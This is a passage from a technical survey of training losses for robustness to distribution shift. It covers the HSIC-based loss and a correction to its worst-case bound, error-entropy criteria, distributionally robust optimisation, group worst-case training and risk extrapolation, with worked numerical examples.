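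Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues (2005), in *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence*, introduced the constrained covariance, which is the largest covariance between a function of one variable and a function of the other when both functions have a norm of at most 1. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, extends it. Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, proposed it as a measure that is easier to compute and analyse. The covariances between all pairs of functions form an operator, the infinite counterpart of a covariance matrix. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ give the strengths of the separate patterns of dependence, and the largest of them is the constrained covariance. HSIC adds up their squares, a form that *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) states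 explicitly:

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \sum_j \sigma_j^2.$$

With a Gaussian kernel on a bounded range of values, HSIC is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

To estimate it from a batch of $m$ examples, the program fills one table with the similarities of the inputs, $K_{ij}=k(x_i,x_j)$, and another with the similarities of the residuals, $R_{ij}=l(r_i,r_j)$. The matrix $H$, with entries $\delta_{ij}-1/m$, subtracts row and column averages. The estimate is

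$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHRH)}{(m-1)^2}.$$

The trace is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centred tables. It is large when similar inputs tend to have similar residuals and different inputs tend to have different ones.

Suppose the inputs are 0, 0, 1, 1, the residuals are −1, −1, 0, 0, and both use the kernel $\exp(-d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance. Each kernel matrix contains 1 for equal values and $e^{-1}\approx 0.368$ for different ones. Centring turns these entries into 0.316 and −0.316. The 16 products of corresponding entries are each about 0.0999. Their sum is 1.598, and dividing by $3^2$ gives 0.178. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

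| Inputs | Residuals | Covariance | HSIC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.178 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1, 0, −1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.01 for all four | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.109 |

The first two rows contain the same residuals in a different order. HSIC therefore depends only on how the errors line up with the inputs and does not measure accuracy.

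### The training algorithm

Greenfeld and Shalit train a model $h_\theta$ as follows.

1. Draw a batch of $m$ source examples.
2. Compute the residuals $r_i = y_i - h_\theta(x_i)$.
3. Fill the tables $K$ and $R$ and compute the HSIC estimate.
4. Change the parameters by a small step that lowers the estimate, and return to step 1 until training converges.
5. Add the average residual on the source data to every prediction.

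The last step is the bias correction. Adding a constant to all predictions shifts all residuals equally, so the distances between them do not change, and neither does the loss. HSIC can therefore determine the model only up to a constant, which is then set using the average label. In classification, the label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so the correction is also a vector.

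The loss is computed on a whole batch rather than summed over examples like cross-entropy, because dependence between residuals and inputs cannot be measured from a single example. The computation for a batch of $m$ examples grows with $m^2$. The optimisation problem is generally non-convex, as Mooij and colleagues noted, so training may stop at a poor solution.

Training with the HSIC-loss can select a different model than training with squared error. In the earlier example with two predictors, the constant predictor $h(x)=1$ has a lower expected squared error than $h(x)=x-0.01$ whenever the probability $\varepsilon$ of the input 0 is below 0.0001. The constant predictor's residuals are −1 at input 0 and 0 at input 1, as in the first row of the table, so its HSIC is positive for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. The other predictor's residual is 0.01 at both inputs, so its HSIC is zero. Training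 with the HSIC-loss therefore selects the second predictor, and the bias correction removes its remaining error.

Two details weaken the example. First, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.00005, the HSIC of the constant predictor is about $4\times10^{-9}$, and only about one in 600 batches of 32 contains a 0. HSIC does prefer the better predictor, but the preference would be hard to detect in practice. Second, squared error would also select the better predictor if it had the same bias correction, because the constant predictor would keep an error of about $\varepsilon$ while the other's error would drop to zero. The example therefore depends on giving only the HSIC method a free constant.

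### The worst-case guarantee and its missing square root

The main theorem limits how much the average loss can rise when the inputs shift. Let $\ell(r)$ be any loss that depends on the residual, such as its square, and let $w(x)$ be the density ratio between target and source. The theorem considers all targets whose ratio belongs to the function space of the input kernel with a norm of at most $M_F$. The loss must belong to the function space of the residual kernel, with a norm of at most $M_G$. In the form that Greenfeld and Shalit published, the theorem reads

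$$\sup_{\text{targets}} \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell(r)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\ell(r)] \;\le\; M_F M_G\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,r).$$

The developer can estimate HSIC from source data alone, which is what makes the result useful for unknown shifts.

The proof begins with the identity behind importance weighting, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w\,\ell]$. Since the average of $w$ on the source is 1,

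$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w\,\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\ell] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{source}}\big(w(X),\ell(r)\big).$$

The rise in loss therefore equals the covariance between the density ratio $w$ and the loss $\ell$. Dividing $w$ by $M_F$ and $\ell$ by $M_G$ gives two functions with norms of at most 1, so their covariance is at most the constrained covariance $\sigma_1$. The rise is then at most $M_F M_G\,\sigma_1$.

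For the final step, Greenfeld and Shalit use the inequality $\sigma_1 \le \mathrm{HSIC}$, which they attribute to Gretton and colleagues. But HSIC is a sum of squares that includes $\sigma_1^2$, so the correct inequality is $\sigma_1\le\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}$. With Gaussian kernels HSIC never exceeds 1, so the published bound is generally too small.

The four-point example confirms this. Suppose the inputs 0 and 1 are equally common in the source, and the constant predictor has residuals −1 and 0 on them, respectively. The exact HSIC is then $1.598/4^2$, or about 0.100. (The batch estimate was higher because it divides by $3^2$.) The only nonzero singular value is the square root of this, 0.316. If the target contains only the input 0, the average squared error rises from 0.5 to 1. The density ratio is 2 at input 0 and 0 at input 1, and the smallest norm of a function with these values is 2.15.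 The corresponding norm for the loss is 1.08. The published bound would therefore limit the rise to $2.15\times1.08\times0.100\approx0.23$, less than half of the actual rise of 0.5. With the square root, the limit is 0.73.

The corrected theorem still supports the method. A model with a lower HSIC has a smaller bound, and an HSIC of zero rules out any rise in loss within the permitted class of targets. However, the guarantee is weaker, because training has to make HSIC a hundred times smaller to make the bound ten times smaller.

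The correction also affects the guarantee for finite samples. Greenfeld and Shalit prove that, for model families of limited complexity, the estimate of HSIC is close to its true value for all models at once, typically with an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ for $n$ examples. After the square root is taken, this error can add a term of order $n^{-1/4}$ to the bound. Halving that term takes sixteen times as many examples, compared with four times as many for a term of order $n^{-1/2}$.

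A further result covers the whole squared error on the target. With the root restored, it is

$$\sup_{\text{targets}}\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[r^2] \;\le\; 2M_FM_G\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,r)} + b^2 + \sigma^2.$$

Here $b$ is the average gap between the true function and the model on the source, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, which no model can predict. The bias correction removes $b$ apart from sampling error. The factor 2 arises because HSIC limits both the rise in error under the shift and the part of the source error that varies with the input. The result requires function spaces that contain or can approximate the square function and the gap between the true function and the model. Gaussian kernel spaces can only approximate the square function, and closer approximations have ever larger norms, so the constant $M_G$ can be large.

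### Which shifts the guarantee covers

The proof needs a density ratio, so it does not cover rotated digits outside the source support. The loss does not depend on the network's outputs for these digits either, so two networks that give the same outputs on all upright digits have the same HSIC-loss, even if they classify a 7 rotated by 40 degrees differently. If the loss improves accuracy on rotated digits, the improvement must come from how training shapes the network outside the source support, which the theorem does not cover.

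Within the support, the density ratio must be smooth. For a Gaussian kernel, a function's largest absolute value never exceeds its norm, so $M_F$ is at least the ratio's maximum. Suppose slanted digits are eight times as common in the target as in the source, and the loss ranges from 0 to 1. Then the bound on the increase in loss is at least $8\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}$, which is informative only if HSIC is below $1/64$ (about 0.016). If the ratio changes abruptly, HSIC must be even smaller.

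Even a modest ratio can fail the smoothness condition. In an example from Greenfeld and Shalit, the inputs are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with source probabilities proportional to $1/k^2$ and target probabilities proportional to $1/(k+1)^2$. The ratio never exceeds about 2.55, but its deviation from 1 has an infinite norm in the space they consider. They accept a smaller class of targets in return for a tighter bound. For the true function, this bound correctly gives no rise, whereas a bound based only on the largest ratio would still allow a large one.

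Another theorem deals with targets that contain only a part $A$ of the source. Let $A$ have source probability at least $c$, and let some function in the space lie within $\delta$ of the indicator of $A$, which is 1 inside $A$ and 0 outside. With the root restored, the average loss on $A$ is at most

$$\frac{M_FM_G\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,r)}}{c} + \Big(\frac{2\delta}{c}+1\Big)\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\ell(r)].$$

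If we know only the average loss on the source, the loss on a part that makes up 5% of it could be up to 20 times that average. If HSIC is zero and $\delta$ is 0.001, the theorem reduces this factor to 1.04.

But $\delta$ can be that small only if a gap separates $A$ from the rest of the source. The indicator of $A$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of $A$, and without a gap, a continuous function must differ from it by at least 0.5 somewhere near the jump. Handwriting slant varies continuously, so no gap separates digits that lean by more than 10 degrees from the others. With $\delta = 0.5$ the factor becomes $1/c + 1$, or 21 for the 5% group, which is worse than the simple bound. The theorem is therefore more useful for separate clusters, such as images from two different instruments, than for a slice of a continuous range.

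According to Greenfeld and Shalit, the main theoretical limitations are that only the input distribution may change and that the change must be smooth. Their proofs also assume additive noise independent of the input, an assumption that causes further difficulties in classification.

### Noisy class labels

Suppose two inputs are equally common, and the label is 1 with probability 0.9 at the first and 0.6 at the second. The best possible model outputs exactly these probabilities. At the first input, its residual is 0.1 with probability 0.9 and −0.9 with probability 0.1. At the second, it is 0.4 with probability 0.6 and −0.6 with probability 0.4. The residual averages zero at both inputs, but its variance is 0.09 at the first and 0.24 at the second, and the input can be identified from the residual alone. With the inputs coded as 0 and 1 and the kernel $\exp(-d^2)$, HSIC is about 0.0047.

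With labels coded as 0 and 1, residuals can be exactly independent of the input only when the input determines every label, or when all inputs have the same label probability and so carry no information about the label. If the label at an input is uncertain, the residual has two possible values, exactly 1 apart, so another input has the same residual distribution only if its prediction and label probability are both the same.

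The minimum of the loss also moves away from the truth. The table shows the predictions that minimise the exact HSIC in this example, after the bias correction, for three kernels on the residuals.

| Residual kernel | First input (true probability 0.90) | Second input (true probability 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| $\exp(-0.1\,d^2)$ | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| $\exp(-d^2)$ | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| $\exp(-10\,d^2)$ | 0.75 | 0.75 |

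With a wide kernel, HSIC behaves like ordinary covariance, which is zero when the average residual is zero at both inputs. With a narrow kernel, any two different residuals count as almost unrelated, so the minimum is a model that ignores the input, because this gives both inputs the same two residual values. More data would not help, since these are the minima for unlimited data. The middle row uses $\gamma=1$, which Greenfeld and Shalit chose for the residuals of digits, and its error is small.

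Yamada, Sugiyama and Sese (2011), in *Least-Squares Independence Regression for Non-Linear Causal Inference under Non-Gaussian Noise*, pointed out that the kernel width strongly affects HSIC's sensitivity and that users of the original method had to set it by hand. Mooij and colleagues followed the usual rule of setting the width to the median distance between data points, but Yamada and colleagues noted that this rule does not always work well. They replaced HSIC with a form of mutual information whose settings can be chosen by cross-validation.

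Greenfeld and Shalit offer two arguments for using the loss in classification, where the noise is not additive. The first is based on the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores that the network turns into probabilities. This gradient is the prediction minus the label, which is the residual with its sign reversed. If residuals are independent of inputs, the gradients carry no information about the inputs, so no group of inputs needs a different correction from the others. This is a good reason to want the same average residual at every input. But independence requires the whole distribution of residuals to be the same, and in the example above the true probabilities already give an average gradient of zero at each input.

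The other argument is that a good prediction should contain all the information the input provides about the label. Formally, $Y$ should be independent of $X$ given $h(X)$, a condition related to the one behind invariant risk minimisation, a method for training on several environments. If the residual is independent of the input, this condition holds, because the label is the residual plus a constant once the prediction is fixed. The converse is false, because a classifier that correctly predicts probabilities of 0.9 for some inputs and 0.6 for others meets the condition, but its residuals still depend on the input.

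These arguments make the HSIC-loss reasonable when the input nearly determines the label, as it does for most handwritten digits. They support it less for tasks such as diagnosis, where patients with the same measurements often have different outcomes.

### Why smaller batches worked better

Greenfeld and Shalit tested the HSIC-loss on linear regression with 100 inputs. The source inputs were uniform between −1 and 1, and the target inputs followed a Gaussian distribution. The HSIC-loss did about as well as squared error under Gaussian noise and absolute error under Laplacian noise, the best-suited loss in each case. It did better on the target than losses that did not match the noise, especially with few examples. The result is encouraging, but the main theorem does not cover it because the Gaussian distribution produces inputs outside the source range. A linear model can extrapolate to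 those inputs because the true function is linear.

In the same experiment, batches of 64 or 128 examples gave considerably worse results than batches of 32. This was surprising because the batch estimate of HSIC has a bias of order $1/m$, where $m$ is the batch size, so larger batches should make training more accurate. Greenfeld and Shalit left the explanation for future work.

The bias itself may be part of the explanation. If the residuals are independent of the inputs, the true HSIC is zero, but with Gaussian kernels the expected value of the batch formula is

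$$\frac{V_X V_R}{m-1}, \qquad V_R = 1-\mathbb{E}[l(r,r')],$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the residuals of two independently drawn examples and $V_X$ is the same quantity for the inputs. $V_R$ is small when residuals lie close together. Minimising the biased estimate therefore rewards residuals with little spread, much as an ordinary loss does, and the reward is about four times as strong with batches of 32 as with batches of 128. An unbiased estimator exists, and *HIDE and Seek* (2025), which uses HSIC to detect errors by language models, recommends it for small samples. Training with that estimator would be a direct test of this explanation. If the bias is what helps, small batches should lose their advantage.

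### Mutual information and error entropy

Dependence can also be measured by mutual information, which Mooij and colleagues considered better motivated in theory but hard to estimate. Yu, Alesiani and colleagues, in *Measuring Dependence with Matrix-based Entropy Functional* (2021), developed an estimator of mutual information that can serve as a training loss, and used it in place of HSIC. They also stated that minimising the mutual information between input and residual is equivalent to minimising the entropy of the residual, a criterion long familiar in signal processing. Silvestrin, Yu and Hoogendoorn give the derivation in *Revisiting the Robustness of the Minimum Error Entropy Criterion* (2023).

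Entropy, written $H(\cdot)$ here, measures how uncertain a quantity is, and the mutual information $I$ is the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. For the residual $e = y - f(x)$,

$$I(x;e) = H(e) - H(e|x).$$

Once $x$ is known, $f(x)$ is a fixed number, and subtracting a fixed number from $y$ does not change its uncertainty. So $H(e|x) = H(y|x)$, and

$$I(x;e) = H(e) - H(y|x).$$

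The last term depends only on the data. The model with the lowest error entropy therefore also has the lowest mutual information between input and residual, even though the error entropy does not involve the inputs.

Silvestrin and colleagues conclude that the criterion protects against covariate shift and that any measure of independence could replace HSIC. The argument is complete when the mutual information reaches zero and the target stays within the source support. When some dependence remains, the equivalence does not bound the rise in target error, whereas the theorem for HSIC does. Squared error splits in a similar way. With additive noise, the variance of the residual is the variance of $f^\star(x)-f(x)$, where $f^\star$ is the true function, plus the variance of the noise. If the model family contains $f^\star$, minimising the variance of the errors therefore also removes their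 dependence on the input, but the losses rank imperfect models differently.

Noisy class labels are a bigger problem for exact mutual information than for HSIC with a wide kernel. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the true model has four different residuals and an error entropy of 1.19 (using natural logarithms). A model that always predicts 0.75 has only two residuals and an entropy of 0.56. Minimizing mutual information would therefore select the second model, which ignores the input.

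Practical estimators soften this effect because their kernels treat nearby residuals as similar. One common version, for quadratic Rényi entropy, maximises the average Gaussian-kernel similarity $\kappa(e_i-e_j)$ over all pairs of residuals. This is the same kind of quantity as $\mathbb{E}[l(r,r')]$ in the bias of the HSIC batch formula, so training on small batches already includes a mild form of error-entropy minimisation. The equivalence also holds only approximately for these estimators. When Yu and colleagues trained networks on images of clothing, the entropy loss and the mutual-information loss gave different accuracies on rotated images.

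### Later uses

The HSIC-loss assumes that the label's other causes are unrelated to the input. If a hidden variable affects both the input and the label, this assumption fails, and even the true function leaves residuals that depend on the input. In *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022) instead make the residuals independent of an instrument, a variable that influences the input but affects the label only through the input. They prove that a version of their method is worst-case optimal when the shift comes from sufficiently strong changes in the instrument. The developer must know a valid instrument, which collections of digit images usually lack.

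The same version adds an ordinary prediction loss to the HSIC term. Saengkyongam and colleagues give the prediction loss the largest weight for which an independence test detects no dependence in the residuals. They note that the problem is non-convex, which makes guarantees for the optimisation hard to obtain, and suggest starting from a least-squares solution.

More recent methods for classification also keep an ordinary loss but measure dependence between a network's internal features instead of its residuals. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, generated 40,000 points from two binary variables, $A$ and $B$. In most of the data $B$ copied $A$, but in 400 examples they set $B$ at random. An ordinary network predicted $A$ with almost 100% accuracy when $B$ copied it, but 59% when $B$ was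 random. In the random examples, the features for $A$ and $B$ remained strongly dependent, with a normalised HSIC of 0.79. Giving the 400 examples more weight reduced this to 0.54 and raised accuracy to 69%. Their method, RepLIn, penalises the dependence directly but needs examples in which somebody has changed a known variable.

*H-SPLID* (2025) splits a network's features into a part that should matter for the label and a part that should not. It adds HSIC penalties to cross-entropy to limit how much the first part depends on the image and how much the second depends on the label. In a test of robustness to image backgrounds, accuracy was 34% with cross-entropy alone, 43% to 46% after adding either the HSIC penalties or another set of terms that separate the two parts, and 57% with both. Cross-entropy favours the true probabilities even when labels are noisy, so a method that adds a dependence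 penalty to it need not rely on the HSIC-loss to determine them. But H-SPLID's penalties are not the HSIC of the residuals, so Greenfeld and Shalit's theorem does not apply to them.

HSIC is also being used again in causal inference. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) uses it to measure the dependence between the residuals of a treatment and those of an outcome. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) similarly applies it to residuals to test whether two variables are independent given a third. The paper proves that errors in the fitted functions change the HSIC estimate by at most a constant times the errors' average size, so the test becomes reliable as the fits improve.

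In forecasting, *RI-Loss* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards dependence between the residuals and a series of random noise. The paper reports better forecasts on eight benchmarks, but the method is meant to stop models from fitting noise, and the added term does not make errors independent of inputs.

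## Losses for the worst case and for several environments: methods and guarantees

The HSIC-loss guards against a shift indirectly, by making errors look alike at every input. Worst-case training aims at the target loss itself. The developer chooses a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the target might follow, and training minimises the expected loss on the least favourable of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(x,y;\theta)].$$

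This is also called distributionally robust optimisation, and its usefulness depends on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the source distribution, the formula reduces to ordinary training. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution, the formula gives the model's loss on the single worst input, which is rarely useful.

### The worst fraction of the data

A common choice of $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the source. The density ratio between such a group and the source never exceeds $1/\alpha$. The least favourable group consists of the fraction $\alpha$ of the data with the highest losses, and its average loss equals

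$$\min_{\eta}\;\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers by zero. The best $\eta$ is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction, and the second term adds the average excess above it. This form makes training practical, because gradient descent can adjust $\eta$ together with the model's parameters.

Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of inputs and 2.0 on the remaining 10%, while model B has a loss of 0.4 everywhere.

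| | Average loss | Worst 50% | Worst 20% | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.29 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

ERM selects A, while worst-case training selects B for any of these three fractions. If the hard inputs grow from 10% to half of the target, A's loss rises to 1.05 and B's stays at 0.40. If the target matches the source, B's loss is 0.11 higher than A's. For fractions above about 63%, worst-case training also selects A, so the developer still has to judge how large a shift to expect.

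The guarantee requires weaker conditions on the density ratio than the one for the HSIC-loss. The ratio must stay below $1/\alpha$ but need not be smooth. It must still exist, so the guarantee does not cover digits at angles that the source never contains.

### Hidden subpopulations and noisy labels

Ranking individual examples by their loss is a problem when labels are noisy, because the worst 10% may be mostly ordinary images with wrong labels. Covariate shift could not produce a target distribution made up of such examples, since it leaves $P(y|x)$ unchanged. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, therefore average the loss over the possible labels at each input before taking the worst fraction of inputs. In the formula above, $\mathbb{E}[\ell\,|\,x]$ replaces $\ell$. The method requires knowing the size of the smallest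 subpopulation that matters, but not which subpopulations exist.

Fitting a regression line through the origin illustrates the difference between worst-case training on individual examples and averaging out the noise first. For 15% of the data, $x$ lies between −1 and 0 and $y = |x|$ exactly. For the other 85%, $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and $y$ is $x$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary training gives a slope of 1, which fits the majority but leaves the minority with an average absolute error of 1. The best compromise is a slope near 0. Worst-case training on individual examples concentrates on noisy points from the majority, so it greatly overestimates the loss of any real subpopulation. Averaging out the noise first shifts the focus to the minority.

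The difficulty is that $\mathbb{E}[\ell\,|\,x]$ is unknown when each input occurs only once. If $m$ annotators label each of $n$ images, a simple average works, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{\min(m,n)}$. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues rewrite the excess loss as a search over weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[\ell|x]-\eta)_+\big] = \sup_{0\le h(x)\le 1}\mathbb{E}\big[h(x)(\ell-\eta)\big].$$

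They then require $h$ to change gradually with $x$, so that similar inputs receive similar weights. A single mislabelled image therefore cannot receive a large weight unless its neighbours also have high losses.

In simulations, they compared several ways of restricting $h$. Performance degraded least with kernel functions as the number of inputs grew from 2 to 50, but other smooth functions gave lower losses overall. When they trained for the worst 15% and tested on the worst 5%, only smooth functions with a limit on their average size, rather than their maximum, still gave reasonable models. They analyse this class further.

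Duchi and colleagues' convergence guarantee is weak for images. The error term shrinks like $n^{-(p-1)/(d+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ is the number of inputs and $p$ is at most 2. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the term shrinks like $n^{-1/785}$ at best, and no realistic amount of data would make it noticeably smaller. They report low worst-case losses even when $d$ is large, and conjecture that the error shrinks faster than the guarantee implies. The argument for using the method on images is therefore mostly empirical.

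### An objection for classification

Worst-case training can lose its benefit when classifiers are judged by their error rate, which is what users usually care about. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied sets of distributions that reweight individual examples up to some overall limit. If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the worst reweighting puts more weight on all the errors. The worst-case error rate then depends only on the ordinary error rate, and the two rank any pair of classifiers the same way as long as the worst-case rate stays below 100%.

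In the earlier importance-weighting example, ERM selected the classifier that often failed on tilted digits because its error rate on the source was 4.8%, compared with 6.2% for the other classifier. On the worst tenth of the source, these rates become 48% and 62%, so the worst-case criterion selects the same classifier.

Hu and colleagues prove two related results for losses such as cross-entropy, which training normally uses instead of the error rate. With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, worst-case training can return the classifier with the lowest possible error on the source. With limited data and any model that has a single numerical output, every stationary point of worst-case training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, one that penalizes large mistakes more heavily. A steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers and does not necessarily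 reduce errors on a shifted target.

Under covariate shift, the best classifier for the source is also the best for every target inside the source's support, so the result for unrestricted models is not really an objection. The objection matters for limited models, where the remedy is to stop the reweighting from singling out individual errors. Duchi and colleagues argue that their smooth weights do this. Averaging over labels would not be enough for clean digits, because each input has only one possible label and there is nothing to average.

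Hu and colleagues instead let the developer sort the training data into groups, for example by time or place of collection, and allow only the proportions of the groups to change. For one common way of limiting the change, and provided that the limit $\delta$ is not too large, the worst-case loss becomes

$$R(\theta) + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_{z} p(z)\,\big(R_z(\theta)-R(\theta)\big)^2},$$

where $R$ is the ordinary loss, $R_z$ the loss in group $z$ and $p(z)$ the group's share of the source. The second term is the standard deviation between groups. With upright and tilted digits as the groups and $\delta = 0.5$, the two classifiers from the example score 10.7% and 6.6%, so the criterion now prefers the one that copes with both.

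Their experiments with linear models agree with this analysis. In one, they merged the ten MNIST digits into two classes and treated the original digits as groups. Ordinary training had an error rate of 13.3% on unshifted data and 22.6% under the worst change of proportions. Reweighting individual examples was slightly worse on both, at 13.7% and 23.2%. Reweighting groups lowered the worst-case rate to 19.9% but raised the rate on unshifted data to 17.3%. The test used the same groups and the same limit as the training.

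More recent theory is more favourable to worst-case training. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives finite-sample bounds on the loss in the target environment, which earlier theory had largely left out. In these bounds, the terms caused by the shift are better for worst-case training than for ERM. However, this result compares only bounds, and a smaller bound on the loss does not contradict what Hu and colleagues proved about error rates.

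### Moving examples instead of reweighting them

Reweighting cannot produce an input that the source lacks. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, use a set of distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the source, which allows examples to move to new places. They measure the distance between the features $g(x)$ that the network computes in its last hidden layer, because images that differ greatly in their pixels can still have similar features. Labels may not change. Since the exact problem is intractable, they replace the fixed distance by a penalty of strength $\gamma$:

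$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\Big[\sup_{x'}\Big\{\ell(x',y;\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2\Big\}\Big].$$

The inner search looks for an altered image $x'$ on which the current network has a high loss but whose features are still close to those of the original. For large $\gamma$, the expression is approximately the ordinary loss plus a multiple of its squared gradient with respect to the features, so minimising it favours models whose loss changes little when the features change.

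In each of $K$ rounds, the algorithm for digits trains the network for 100 steps on the current data. It then copies the images, changes the pixels of each copy in 15 gradient steps that increase the expression in braces, and adds the copies to the training set with their old labels. After the last round, it trains the network on the full set. The method is therefore both a way to minimize a worst-case loss and a form of data augmentation, but it alters images using the network's gradients instead of a list of transformations. Like other augmentation, it assumes that the changes preserve the labels, and nothing checks that an altered 7 still looks like a 7 to a person.

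Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other collections. The table gives accuracies for $\gamma = 1$.

| Test digits | ERM | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.3% | 28.4% | 33.5% |
| MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds) | 54.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| SYN (computer-generated digits) | 40.6% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
| USPS (scanned handwritten digits) | 78.9% | 77.8% | 76.8% |

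Four rounds raised accuracy by about four to five points on the three collections that differ most from MNIST. On SVHN, the network still misread two thirds of the digits, and the standard deviation between runs was about three points, so single comparisons there are uncertain. But the gains appeared across a wide range of $\gamma$. On USPS, which resembles MNIST, accuracy fell by two points. Volpi and colleagues attribute this drop to the method's aim, which favors difficult targets over easy ones.

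A developer without target data cannot tune $\gamma$. Volpi and colleagues suggest training several networks with different values of $\gamma$ and using the most confident one for each test image. They also compared their method with ADDA, which uses unlabelled target images. ADDA was clearly better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M, but worse on SYN.

A second experiment used simulated street scenes, in which the network had to label every pixel. When the network was trained on highway scenes at night, the method improved its score in all ten combinations of city and weather or time of day. When the network was trained on spring scenes from a city resembling New York, the method lowered its score on the highway in all five conditions. Training on hard examples found near one source can evidently either improve or worsen performance on the target.

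### Several environments: group worst-case training and risk extrapolation

With one source, the developer has to guess how conditions might vary. Training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, contain some evidence about it. Let $R_e(\theta)$ be the average loss in environment $e$. Group worst-case training, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, minimises the largest of these losses:

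$$\min_\theta\;\max_{e}\;R_e(\theta).$$

The loss on a mixture of environments is the average of their losses, weighted by their proportions, so it cannot exceed the largest one. The method therefore bounds the loss on every target that mixes the training environments in new proportions, even if $P(y|x)$ differs between them. It corresponds to the remedy of Hu and colleagues with no limit on how much the proportions can change.

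It is less clear how much this changes a large network. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) cites Sagawa and colleagues, who substantially improved accuracy on rare groups with a network that could fit all the training data. But the theorem by Zhai and colleagues that reweighting leaves such networks close to the ERM solution also covers worst-case training.

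*Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) develops theory for a related method, including the case of covariate shift. There, the analysis weights each source's residuals by a bounded function of the input and also averages over target inputs, which are unavailable when the shift is unknown.

Krueger and colleagues wanted to cover targets more extreme than any mixture. Their method, risk extrapolation, allows negative weights down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$:

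$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\;\sum_{e}\lambda_e R_e(\theta).$$

With $\lambda_{\min}=0$ this is group worst-case training. With $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ and two environments, the worse environment gets a weight of 2 and the other a weight of −1. If 10% of the digits are tilted in the first environment and 20% in the second, and the second is worse, the weighted combination describes a target with 30% tilted digits. The method extends proportions but not angles. If the first environment contains only upright digits and the second only digits at 15 degrees, the same weights give upright digits a negative probability and include no digits at 30 degrees.

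A simpler version penalises the variance of the losses. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) gives it as

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_e R_e(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big).$$

Both versions can select a model that has a higher loss than another model in every training environment. Suppose there are two environments, and model B has a loss of 0.40 in both, while model C has losses of 0.30 and 0.38. ERM and group worst-case training select C. Risk extrapolation with $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ gives C a score of $2\times0.38-0.30=0.46$ and B a score of 0.40, so it selects B.

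This can be right if the gap between C's losses comes from a feature that will be even more misleading in the target, but it is wrong if the second environment merely has blurrier images, because B then loses accuracy with no benefit. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a poor fit from noise in the data. Group worst-case training is safer in this respect because, under covariate shift, the true $P(y|x)$ has the lowest expected cross-entropy at every input, so no other model can have a lower worst-case loss. A variance penalty, by contrast, can move training away from the true model.

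### Invariant risk minimisation

Some correlations hold in every training environment but vary in strength. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows photographed mostly on grass and camels mostly in deserts. A network can learn to classify the landscape and then fail on a cow at the beach. If the share of cows on grass is 80% in one country and 90% in another, the difference suggests that the background is not a reliable clue.

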